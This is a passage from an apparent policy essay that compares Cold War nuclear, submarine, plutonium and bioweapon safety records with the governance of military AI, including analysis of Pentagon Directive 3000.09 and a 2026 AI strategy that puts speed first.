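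Officers became more willing to accept the locks when they saw that they could send locked weapons to more places. In a crisis, they could disperse the bombs to make them harder to destroy and still keep control of them.

In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, its main land-based missile in the United States, until a feasibility study was ready (US Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, reports that the launch centres eventually had an eight-digit code, but that until 1977 it was always 00000000. The Air Force has denied this to Congress. Blair cites in response a 1973 Air Force manual, which instructs crews to keep the dials at 00000000 under normal conditions.

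Bruce Blair's account is convincing, although the panel was not strictly a permissive action link. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that it controlled the missile's launch and was not a lock inside the warhead. Bellovin also notes that the locks were meant to stop people who had seized a weapon, not American launch officers.

Real codes arrived in 1977 because the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, wanted to save money by using fewer crews. The Soviet Union and the fear of rogue officers had little to do with it. The remaining crews would work more often, so the command decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. That broke the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, and the command compensated by removing the launch code from the control centre. The new safeguard let it relax an old one, much as the locks in Europe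 let commanders spread their bombs more widely. Both are examples of risk compensation, though the net effect may still have been safer.

The Navy long resisted locks on its submarine missiles, because a submarine might be unable to receive a code in wartime. It relied instead on procedures that involved much of the crew. But a safety review of one Polaris missile found that a knowledgeable sailor could tamper with the circuits and launch it. The Navy proposed a cheaper repair, but civilian officials rejected it and made the Navy spend millions of dollars on a better one.

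### The accident record

The Pentagon's official list has 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion. Reese adds, in a 1986 teaching document for the Defense Nuclear Agency, that none caused even a partial nuclear explosion and that only two spread nuclear material widely.

The total number of accidents depends on what officials chose to count. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) traces the official list from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, and notes that it leaves out four failed launches of Thor missiles in 1962. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in incidents by 1968. Most of these incidents were minor, but there were probably many chances for something worse.

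On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of about four megatons each. One fell freely and smashed into a field. The break-up pulled out the safety pins of the other, which then behaved almost as if the crew had released it over a target. Its parachute opened, and it went through the arming sequence until a single switch, still set to "safe", stopped it.

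Sandia had already designed a modification kit that would have made this type of bomb respond better to such an accident. The kit existed, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that the armed forces installed such kits promptly.

Five years later, on 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain. The chemical explosive in some of the weapons detonated when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. The Navy took until April to recover one bomb from the sea.

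On 21 January 1968 another B-52 with four bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. Fire destroyed the bombs and contaminated the ice. The bomber had been monitoring the missile-warning radar at Thule. If there had been a nuclear explosion there, American commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have expected at the start of a Soviet attack, and they could have mistaken the accident for one.

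All three bombers were flying with live weapons so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground. After Palomares, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried to end these flights, but military leaders objected and a few continued. The United States stopped them the day after the Thule crash. By then it had missiles in silos and submarines that could survive an attack, so it lost less by ending the flights than it would have in 1961.

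Ending the flights probably did more for safety than any single device. The House Armed Services Committee panel found no accident after 1968 in which an American weapon had scattered plutonium, even though most of the stockpile still had the old explosive and much of it still had the old wiring. The government could have ended the flights at any time, without any new invention, but did so only after two crashes on the territory of allies.

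In 1980 an explosion in a missile silo in Arkansas threw a warhead out of the ground. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), this led the Pentagon to publish its list of 32 accidents. Blair counts nearly 1,500 lesser incidents with Air Force weapons from 2009 to 2013, ranging from broken handling equipment to deliberate breaches of the safety rules.

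### False warnings

A bomb that goes off by accident mostly harms the country that owns it, but a false report of an attack endangers both sides. False alarms are therefore a test of how states handle a shared risk.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused a false warning in which the number of incoming missiles kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. There was another false warning three days later.

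The best-known Soviet case occurred on 26 September 1983, during a period of high tension. A new satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alert.

Backup checks caught the American false alarms, and one man's judgement caught the Soviet one. None of these alarms made a launch order nearly certain, but each used up some of the few minutes available to leaders. Leaders would have had so little time because both countries had plans to fire their missiles before enemy warheads could destroy them. Such plans protect the owner's missiles but make the rival's false alarms more dangerous. According to another National Security Archive collection, the military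 adviser William Odom once recommended dropping the American option to launch on warning, but the government ignored his advice. Later presidential candidates, including George W. Bush, criticised the high state of alert, but the Minuteman force still has that ability.

### The Soviet side

Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) says that the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear accidents, but Moscow never published a list like the Pentagon's. The best-known Soviet cases are submarines lost at sea. K-129 sank in the Pacific in 1968 with three nuclear missiles, and K-219 sank in the Atlantic in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube.

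In some ways the Soviet Union was more cautious. In the early years it generally stored warheads away from missiles and bombers, under separate guards, and it is not known to have flown routine patrols with live nuclear weapons. These practices made an accident less likely, but they also made a fast response impossible. The leadership probably adopted them more because it distrusted its own officers than because it feared accidents. The United States likewise installed coded locks fastest where it feared that someone else could take control of its bombs. Both governments seem to have worried more about disobedience and theft than about crashes and fires.

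The comparison also shows that rivalry left states room to choose how they handled their weapons. Two states facing the same threat handled theirs quite differently, at least until the Soviet Union also put large missile forces on alert.

### Can a good organisation prevent accidents?

Some researchers hold that well-run organisations can operate very dangerous technology with hardly any serious accidents. Their examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Such organisations put safety first, build in backups, train people until good habits are automatic, and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow took the opposing view in 1984, arguing that some systems will have accidents however well they are managed. He called these "normal accidents", in which parts of the system interact in ways nobody foresees and a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

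Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear forces. Their money, strict discipline and obvious reasons for care made them the organisation most likely to confirm the optimistic theory. Sagan concluded that backups, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe. A conference abstract by Sagan gives three reasons. Extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, so one event can defeat several of them. Failures spread quickly through closely linked systems. Members of an organisation also have their own interests, which make it harder to learn from near-accidents.

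Goldsboro illustrates the first reason. Four safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 10,000 times if their failures were independent, but the break-up of one aircraft disabled every safeguard on the bomb except the last. In 1979 a tool for testing and training caused the kind of false alarm that the warning system was supposed to prevent. On learning, the 1990 panel was concerned that people had known of serious problems for at least a decade without addressing them.

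In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also doubt that the findings about reliable organisations apply to complex, high-risk systems. But the optimists can reply that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Sagan's theory is also hard to refute, since a near-miss counts as evidence of danger even when the safeguards worked.

The record supports a position between the two. The nuclear forces learned, and their weapons were much safer in 1990 than in 1960. But they learned slowly, usually after a public disaster or under pressure from civilians, Congress or the press. Most of the engineers who pressed for repairs worked for a civilian laboratory outside the military chain of command. The armed forces' fear of harming themselves was therefore not enough to make them act promptly, but it gave insiders a strong argument once outsiders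 were listening.

### What eighty years without an accidental explosion prove

About eighty years have passed without an accidental nuclear explosion. If the risk is a constant p a year, the chance of eighty years without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰. The next table gives this chance for some values of p.

| Risk of an accidental explosion per year | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
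| 3.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have made the record less than 5 per cent likely. This rules out risks above 3.7 per cent a year. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three approximates the upper limit after n trials without an event as 3/n, which here is 3/80.

A risk of 3.7 per cent a year would be unsafe, since it would mean an accidental explosion every 27 years on average. The record of no accidental explosions makes a risk that high unlikely, but it hardly distinguishes between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, because such a record is only about twice as probable at the lower figure. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 per cent would take some 3,000 years without an explosion.

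The risk has not been constant either. If the end of airborne alert in 1968 changed the risk fundamentally, only the 58 years since then should be counted, and the upper limit rises to about 5 per cent. It rises even though the weapons became safer, because there are fewer years of evidence about the safer ones. The inference is weaker still for accidental nuclear war, because people killed in one would not be alive to count the years.

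Counting accidents instead of years gives a similar answer. If each of the 32 official accidents had the same chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the record puts the upper limit on that chance at about 9 per cent. The 1968 standard was one in a million, and confirming it from experience would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. Wolfgang explains that engineers therefore put two safeguards in series, each with a failure rate of one in 1,000, which a few thousand trials can check. Multiplying the two rates to get one in a million is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and the bomb at Goldsboro is a reason not to assume that they do.

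Other evidence has to fill the gap, and it can reveal unwelcome risks. In the late 1980s, faster computers let designers simulate accidents in three dimensions instead of two. The designers discovered that some warheads already in service were more likely to explode by accident than anyone had believed. The problem had gone unnoticed because those warheads had not had accidents. The House Armed Services Committee panel concluded that nobody could confirm a risk of one in a million for every contingency.

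### How far the comparison with AI goes

Armed forces that use AI face the same conflict between "always" and "never", because they need weapons that always work when ordered and never work otherwise. Stafford and colleagues treat high alert and coded locks as examples of the trade-off they expect with AI weapons. An off switch for a drone swarm would probably meet the same objection as the first coded locks, because an enemy might jam it or trigger it.

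Software spreads more easily than warheads. It took thirteen years to fit half of the American stockpile with modern electrical safety, whereas a developer can send a correction to every copy of a program in days, if the armed forces accept it. But identical copies have identical faults, so a second copy is a poor backup for the first. Theft of software is also worse because, as Stafford and colleagues note, stealing a cyberweapon's code gives the thief the weapon, whereas someone who steals the design of a physical weapon still needs materials and a factory.

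Nuclear warheads came from government laboratories whose engineers stayed responsible for them. These engineers could study one design for thirty years and go to Congress when the armed forces ignored them. A defence ministry that buys a commercial AI model depends on a company with other customers, which may replace the model within months. Unless the government creates a body like Sandia, nobody outside the armed forces will have both the knowledge to find faults in the model and the standing to insist on repairs.

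Weapon designers also knew exactly what they had to prevent, which was an accidental nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. No similar measure exists for an AI system that pursues the wrong goal or gives a commander slightly bad advice. Such failures may leave no visible damage and go unrecorded, so a long period without known accidents would be even weaker evidence of safety than it is for nuclear weapons.

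AI has an advantage here because developers can run a program through three million simulated accidents. They can therefore check for very low failure rates, but only in the situations they included in the simulation. In December 1964, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons had an accident on an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire. The bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination that Wolfgang says their designers had not anticipated.

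## Other arms races: submarines, plutonium, pathogens and the outbreak of war

### Submarines after the Thresher

Neither the American nor the Soviet nuclear arsenal has had an accidental nuclear explosion, so their records don't show which country was more careful. Submarines allow a better comparison because both countries built nuclear-powered ones for the same purposes at about the same time, both lost some, and such losses are hard to hide.

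On 10 April 1963, the USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. It was the first of a new class and the most advanced submarine the US Navy had. The admiral in charge of the technical rules for submarine safety later described the accident to Congress (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were too.

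The Navy believes that a joint burst, spray short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks. In *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018), the Navy's own historian notes that acoustic experts doubt this account, because a leak at that depth would have been loud and the recordings contain no such noise. Whatever sank the boat, the Navy had sent it to sea after finding that one in seven of the tested joints was bad.

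Within two months, the Navy had created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and to get the boat back to the surface if water comes in. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, applies it to every system that touches seawater or would help the boat recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors.

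SUBSAFE certifies a submarine's design, materials, construction and testing, and it accepts only written evidence, so a perfect weld without an inspection record does not count. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes on sea trials, its programme manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence to a senior official. A representative of the engineers who set the rules and another from a separate safety office must attend and agree. Any of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved, and only the engineers can approve an exception to a rule. The programme manager therefore can't waive a safety requirement to deliver the submarine earlier. Designers and senior managers routinely join the sea trials, so they share the danger if the work is bad. A second review follows the trials.

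Sullivan reports that accidents sank 16 American submarines between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then the Navy has lost only the USS Scorpion, in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. This comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Cox lists only three submarines in active service that sank by accident between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, including the Thresher. With the Scorpion, that makes four losses since the war. If the yearly risk had stayed the same from 1945 until today, the chance that at least three of the four would fall in those first 18 years is about 3 per cent. But the Thresher's loss was the reason for the programme, so it arguably should not count as evidence that the programme worked. Excluding the Thresher raises the figure to about 12 per cent.

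The numbers alone are therefore only suggestive. More direct evidence comes from 2005, when the USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the damaged hull held together well enough for the crew to surface.

A review of the programme in the mid-1980s found that success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had already set up an independent office to audit the work by then. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

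### Why Soviet submarines did worse

Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Retired Admiral Analyzes Kursk* (2001) gives Greenpeace's count of submarines lost since the Second World War. In *Health Effects of Onboard Radiation Accidents in the Soviet Nuclear Submarines*, Kochetkov, Barabanova and Barchukov count eight severe reactor accidents, five from failed cooling and three from partial chain reactions. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* reports that three Soviet reactor accidents killed a total of 27 people and that the American, British and French navies have had no reactor accidents. The next table compares the two rivals.

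| | United States | Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines lost, 1945–2001 | 4 | 11 |
| Nuclear-powered submarines lost | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear-powered submarines lost after SUBSAFE began | 1 | 4 |
| Severe reactor accidents on submarines | 0 | 8 |

The gap in sinkings is smaller than one would expect from the Soviet Navy's reputation. If both navies had faced the same risk, a split of four to one or worse for the Soviet side would still occur about 19 per cent of the time. The deadliest submarine accident was that of the American Thresher. The two deadliest Soviet and Russian accidents killed 122 people on and around the B-37 in 1962 and 118 on the Kursk in 2000, according to The Moscow Times' *The Deadliest Submarine Accidents in Soviet and Russian History* (2024).

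The difference in reactor accidents is much harder to explain by chance. If the risks were equal, all eight accidents would be Soviet only once in 256 times. The true Soviet number may be higher. *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov, 2003) reports an environmental group's estimate that at least 15 submarines had reactor accidents. The World Nuclear Association represents the industry and might define an accident narrowly, but a Western accident that killed several sailors would have been difficult to conceal for this long.

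The retired admiral argued in Nezavisimaya Gazeta that every navy has accidents, and that American ships had 71 emergencies in 1989, more than the Soviet Navy ever had in a year. That comparison is unreliable because the two navies did not report their problems equally. The CIA's *Soviet Naval Personnel* (1985) found that the Soviet system encouraged cover-ups at all levels. Sinkings and deaths are a better measure than reported incidents.

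One explanation for the gap is money. Farley's *This Russian Nuclear Submarine Made Scary History by Sinking Twice* points out that the Soviet Union tried to maintain a world-beating military with a second-rate economy. Another is that the Soviet Union started behind and hurried to catch up, like the capable laggard in the formal models. The National Interest's *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer* describes boats with so little radiation shielding that their crews often fell ill. Their reactors also broke down often, which may be why Moscow sent diesel submarines to Cuba in 1962, even though these had to surface every few days. American ships chased them away. If the breakdowns were the reason, haste had left the Soviet Navy unable to use its newest boats in a crisis, and the risk of this had not been enough to make the Soviet Union slow down.

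But the Soviet Union was ahead in some ways. The Komsomolets, which caught fire and sank in 1989, could dive deeper than any other combat submarine. The Kursk sank almost nine years after the Soviet Union dissolved, when Russia was hardly racing. A torpedo that ran on hydrogen peroxide exploded on board. Britain had stopped using hydrogen peroxide in torpedoes after a fatal explosion in 1955.

The organisation of the Soviet Navy explains more of the record. According to the CIA, three in four sailors were conscripts, crews got little training in safety and damage control, and superiors often judged officers by quantity and deadlines at the expense of quality. Submariners were better than the rest. IUSSCAA's *Soviet Era Problems Stil Plague Russian Nuclear Submarine Construction*, a page from an association of American veterans who tracked submarines by sound, says that shipyards often had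 to deliver boats with known faults to meet deadlines. The Thresher's shipyard had worked under a similar rule, which the US Navy abolished.

Between 1962 and 1964, the United States changed who could stop a submarine from going to sea, while it stayed about as rich and faced the same rival. This is the best reason to think that institutions matter separately from wealth and position in the race. But SUBSAFE can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't cover reactors. A separate organisation under Admiral Hyman Rickover controlled the design of American naval reactors and the training of their crews from the start, and it had the authority to keep a boat in port.

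Money still matters because inspections are expensive. After the Komsomolets sank, a commission spent a year on experiments and blamed poor design and construction, unreliable equipment, weak survival training and a badly organised rescue service. The admiral wrote that the country's long crisis had kept it from acting on those findings.

### Plutonium and the people downwind

The Navy needs both its submarines and the sailors who would be lost with them in an accident, but the military had no use for the people who lived near plutonium plants. Harm to these people was still a private risk in the sense that it fell on the state's own population, but the officials who ran the plants bore little of the harm and could keep it secret.

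The Hanford site in Washington State made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. To extract it, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine-131. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so letting the fuel sit for a few months removes nearly all of it. In 1945 Hanford processed the fuel sooner because the bomb program urgently needed plutonium. The site released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131 by 1951, most of it in 1945. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released less than 20 curies.

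In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, Hanford deliberately processed a batch of fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, because the Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium production from the air. The experiment, known as the Green Run, released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine. The usual cooling period of about three months would have reduced the iodine about 600-fold. People living nearby did not learn of the release until 1986.

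Iodine-131 settles on grass, gets into milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. A government-funded study later examined 3,440 people who had been children near Hanford and found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease. The estimates were rough, so the study could have missed a small effect, but it is evidence against a large one.

The longer-lasting problem is liquid waste. Hanford still has 177 underground tanks that held about 56 million gallons of it, and around a third of them have leaked or probably leaked. Official estimates of the remaining clean-up cost have ranged from about $300 billion to over $600 billion.

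People in and around Mayak, the Soviet plant in the Urals, fared far worse. From 1949 to 1956 the plant poured waste containing about 2.75 million curies into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. About 28,000 people lived along the banks, and the authorities eventually moved some 7,500 of them. Inside the plant, average doses in the worst years came close to 1 sievert a year, about fifty times the usual limit for workers today. In September 1957 the cooling of a waste tank failed and the tank exploded, throwing out about 20 million curies. A tenth of that drifted over an area where around 270,000 people lived. Researchers have found that people along the Techa with higher doses had more leukaemia and other cancers, a link they have not found at Hanford.

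Moscow did not admit the explosion until 1989. The CIA had picked up reports of it by the end of the 1950s but also kept them secret. A state usually publicises a rival's failures if it gains from doing so, but the United States had its own plutonium plants to defend.

Mayak's record is consistent with the idea that the laggard takes bigger risks, since Stalin wanted to end the American monopoly as fast as possible. But the Green Run shows that the leader also took risks with its own citizens when the danger to them was slight compared with what the military hoped to learn. Hanford and Mayak both took good care of the plutonium because it was precious, but took less care with the waste because it didn't affect whether a bomb would work.

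Serious clean-up at Hanford began in 1989, when the federal government signed an agreement with its own environmental regulator and Washington State. By then the plant had stopped producing plutonium. The regulators could enforce deadlines, which the people downwind had never been able to do.

### Secrecy and theft

Secrecy hid the harm done by the Soviet biological weapons programme and also added to it. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip up to four kilometres downwind, and animals died as far as 50 kilometres away. A former senior official of the programme later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

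The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have meant admitting a violation. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away the hospital records. Two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. After President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, this material helped a team of American and Russian scientists confirm the real cause.

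After the leak, the Soviet Union kept the programme going and moved large-scale anthrax production to a remote site in Kazakhstan. This protected the people of Sverdlovsk, but not people elsewhere. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times. In the nuclear case, Congress and the press had forced American commanders to make repairs they had put off for years. Nobody could do the same for the Soviet laboratories, because the government did not acknowledge that they existed. There was also little of a race, since the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, although Soviet officials apparently assumed it was cheating.

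Another danger of secret weapons is theft. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, that used it to break into computers. It reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft, which left computers in the United States and allied countries open to anyone else who found the flaw. The agency warned Microsoft after realising that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained its tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue, but many organisations did not install it.

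In May 2017 an attack called WannaCry used the stolen American tool to lock over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments. The next month NotPetya, which used the same tool, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. Stafford and colleagues mention criminal groups as the users of stolen American cyberweapons, but the American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. Two of America's rivals had therefore used the tool within three months of its publication.

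EternalBlue was very reliable, which made its theft worse. Better guarding or an earlier warning to Microsoft would have helped, but better testing would not have. The NSA lost a valuable tool and damaged its reputation, but shipping companies and hospital patients suffered far more.

### Do arms races lead to war?

The greatest shared risk in an arms race is that it might help start a war. In 1979 Michael Wallace, whose strict definition of an arms race Scharre uses, tested whether arms races make war more likely. For each of 99 serious disputes between major powers, Wallace fitted a curve to each side's military spending to find how fast it had been growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two growth rates to get an index that was meant to be high only if both sides were arming quickly.

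Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning sign of war.

Other scholars soon objected to the way Wallace had counted. The two world wars supplied most of the cases, because Wallace entered each pair of opponents separately. Germany against Russia and Germany against France in 1914 count as two wars, for example, though they were part of the same one. Some pairs, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, joined a war already under way. Wallace's index also multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so growth of 10 per cent on both sides got the same score as 50 per cent on one side and 2 per cent on the other, which is not a race. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the study with a different index and found almost no relationship. Sample (1997),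 in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then compared several measures and sets of disputes. The next table includes one of Sample's tests, which uses Diehl's index.

| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl had only 13 arms races, so that result is compatible with either no effect or a large one. Sample found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and war whichever measure or set of disputes she used, and it held when she removed the controversial pairs from the world wars. In her larger set, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if an arms race had come first, but roughly three in four disputes that followed an arms race ended without a war.

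These figures do not show that the arms race caused the war, because rivals that are already likely to fight also have more reason to arm. Suppose there are 500 disputes, 100 between bitter enemies and 400 between milder rivals. War follows 25 per cent of the enemies' disputes and 5 per cent of the milder rivals', whether or not the two sides have armed. But the two sides arm beforehand in 60 per cent of the enemies' disputes and 10 per cent of the milder rivals'. War then follows 17 of the 100 disputes with an arms race (17 per cent) and 28 of the 400 without one (7 per cent), even though arming has no effect on whether war breaks out.

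Germany in the 1930s is a real example of the difficulty. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how Hitler accepted in 1939 that Germany's rivals would eventually out-arm it, and decided to attack before they did. The race probably affected when the war began. But Hitler had rearmed Germany to expand it by force, so it would be odd to blame the war mainly on the weapons.

The data are also biased in the opposite direction, because all three studies in the table start with disputes and so leave out any arms race that deterred one. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) dealt with this by identifying arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and saw no sign that the races deterred either. Restricting the study to rivals removes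 only part of the selection problem, because some rivals are more hostile to each other than others are.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to establish whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious, and the question is still open. Sample found in 2012 that military build-ups raised the risk of war both inside and outside established rivalries, while Rider and two colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2011.

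Newer work on military spending is more reassuring. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found no rise in conflict in the first few years after a country increased its spending. Ten years after an increase of 12 per cent, about the size of a typical yearly change, conflict was about 2 per cent less likely than average, which would lower a risk of 26 per cent to about 25.5 per cent. The risk fell in democracies but rose slightly in autocracies.

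Most of those conflicts were civil wars, however. For wars between states, Benmelech and Monteiro found no clear effect in the country data. They report in their abstract that spending reduces conflict between pairs of countries, but the reduction appears only when they include indirect conflict, such as one state backing the other's enemies. For direct fighting, they again found no significant effect. Spending by one country isn't an arms race, so these results don't contradict Sample's or those of Gibler and colleagues.

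They also found that the same 12 per cent increase raised yearly battle deaths by 1.8 per cent while lowering the spender's own casualties by 3.4 per cent, so the extra deaths were on the other side.

### When competition left lasting safety behind

Arms races have sometimes made a dangerous technology permanently safer. Besides submarines, one example is American naval aviation. In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 people in accidents. Over the following decades, while the Cold War continued, better carriers, standard procedures and stricter training cut the rate of major accidents per flight hour by more than 90%. Planes crashed so often that the Navy could see within a year or two whether a change had worked, and it lost an aircraft and often a trained crew in every crash.

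The Soviet submarine force had the same motive, since it also lost valuable boats and crews, but there the motive did much less to improve safety. Self-interest seems to have worked where people could report faults without being punished and somebody not responsible for the schedule could refuse to approve the work. The Navy set up SUBSAFE in the middle of a race, and the programme has outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years.

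When the victims were outside the armed forces, safety improvements mostly came later and from other organizations. Regulators forced the clean-up at Hanford after production had stopped, and Microsoft had to repair the flaw that the National Security Agency had exploited with EternalBlue. A military AI system that crashes its owner's aircraft will probably attract the kind of attention that made naval aviation safer. If a system harms foreign civilians or is copied by a rival, the case is more like EternalBlue or the pollution of the Techa River, and the owner will have less reason to fix it.

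## What military orders, budgets and contracts say about safety now

American submarines became safer after the Navy stopped programme managers from approving a boat on their own. The Pentagon has a similar rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It has since committed to winning an AI race through speed, a policy in tension with the directive.

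### The rule for autonomous weapons

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person need not approve each attack, because a commander may exercise enough judgment by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive therefore regulates autonomous weapons without banning them.

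A new autonomous weapon needs senior approval before formal development starts and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They need evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from its operator. Operators need a clear way to switch it off, and engineers must test it again after changing its software.

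These approvals do not apply to weapons whose operators choose the targets, or to supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals for an urgent military need, though lawyers must still review the weapon.

Whether a weapon goes to review therefore depends on how the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need only an update, because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. A drone that follows a target chosen by its operator is exempt, but a software update might let it choose another target if it loses the first. The directive also leaves out cyber tools and programs that only recommend targets, though an officer who approves a hundred such recommendations an hour may exercise less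 judgement than one who launches a single autonomous missile.

The directive was still in force in the summer of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. Because the directive is only a policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. However, a law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days.

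### Speed as the measure of success

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 addresses a different worry, that the American military will be too slow. It names seven flagship projects, including one to build AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Each project has a single accountable leader and had six months to give users a first demonstration. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, must measure how fast the projects deploy their software and report the results monthly. It also ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact.

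In its published memo, the Department of War asks for figures on use and mission impact, and makes them the main basis for future funding. It does not ask for a count of errors, accidents or near misses. A project that often failed would presumably score badly on mission impact, and the classified annexes may contain more. But managers who want to keep their budgets have to guess how the department will measure faults, while they can see exactly how it will measure delay.

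Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. This is reasonable for office work, since the developer has already tested the model and a clerk can correct a bad summary. The deadline is much harder to reconcile with Directive 3000.09 if the model controls a weapon, because each new version would need another round of trials. The strategy does ask for designs with replaceable parts, which would also make a faulty model easier to remove.

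Hegseth orders officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The last phrase suggests that he counts testing rules among the policies that get in the way, though one could also read the order as an attempt to speed up testing by removing whatever delays it.

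To clear these obstacles, the strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Taken literally, this power covers Directive 3000.09. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, runs the board, receives the monthly speed figures and is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development. In the submarine programme, by contrast, only engineers with no responsibility for the schedule can grant an exception to a safety rule.

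The most quoted line of the strategy is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment. If he means it in the technical sense, which concerns an AI system's goals, the line is an official statement of the choice that the formal models predict a state in a close race will make. He may instead mean agreement among the department's many offices, in which case the line is an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy.

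### The case for hurrying

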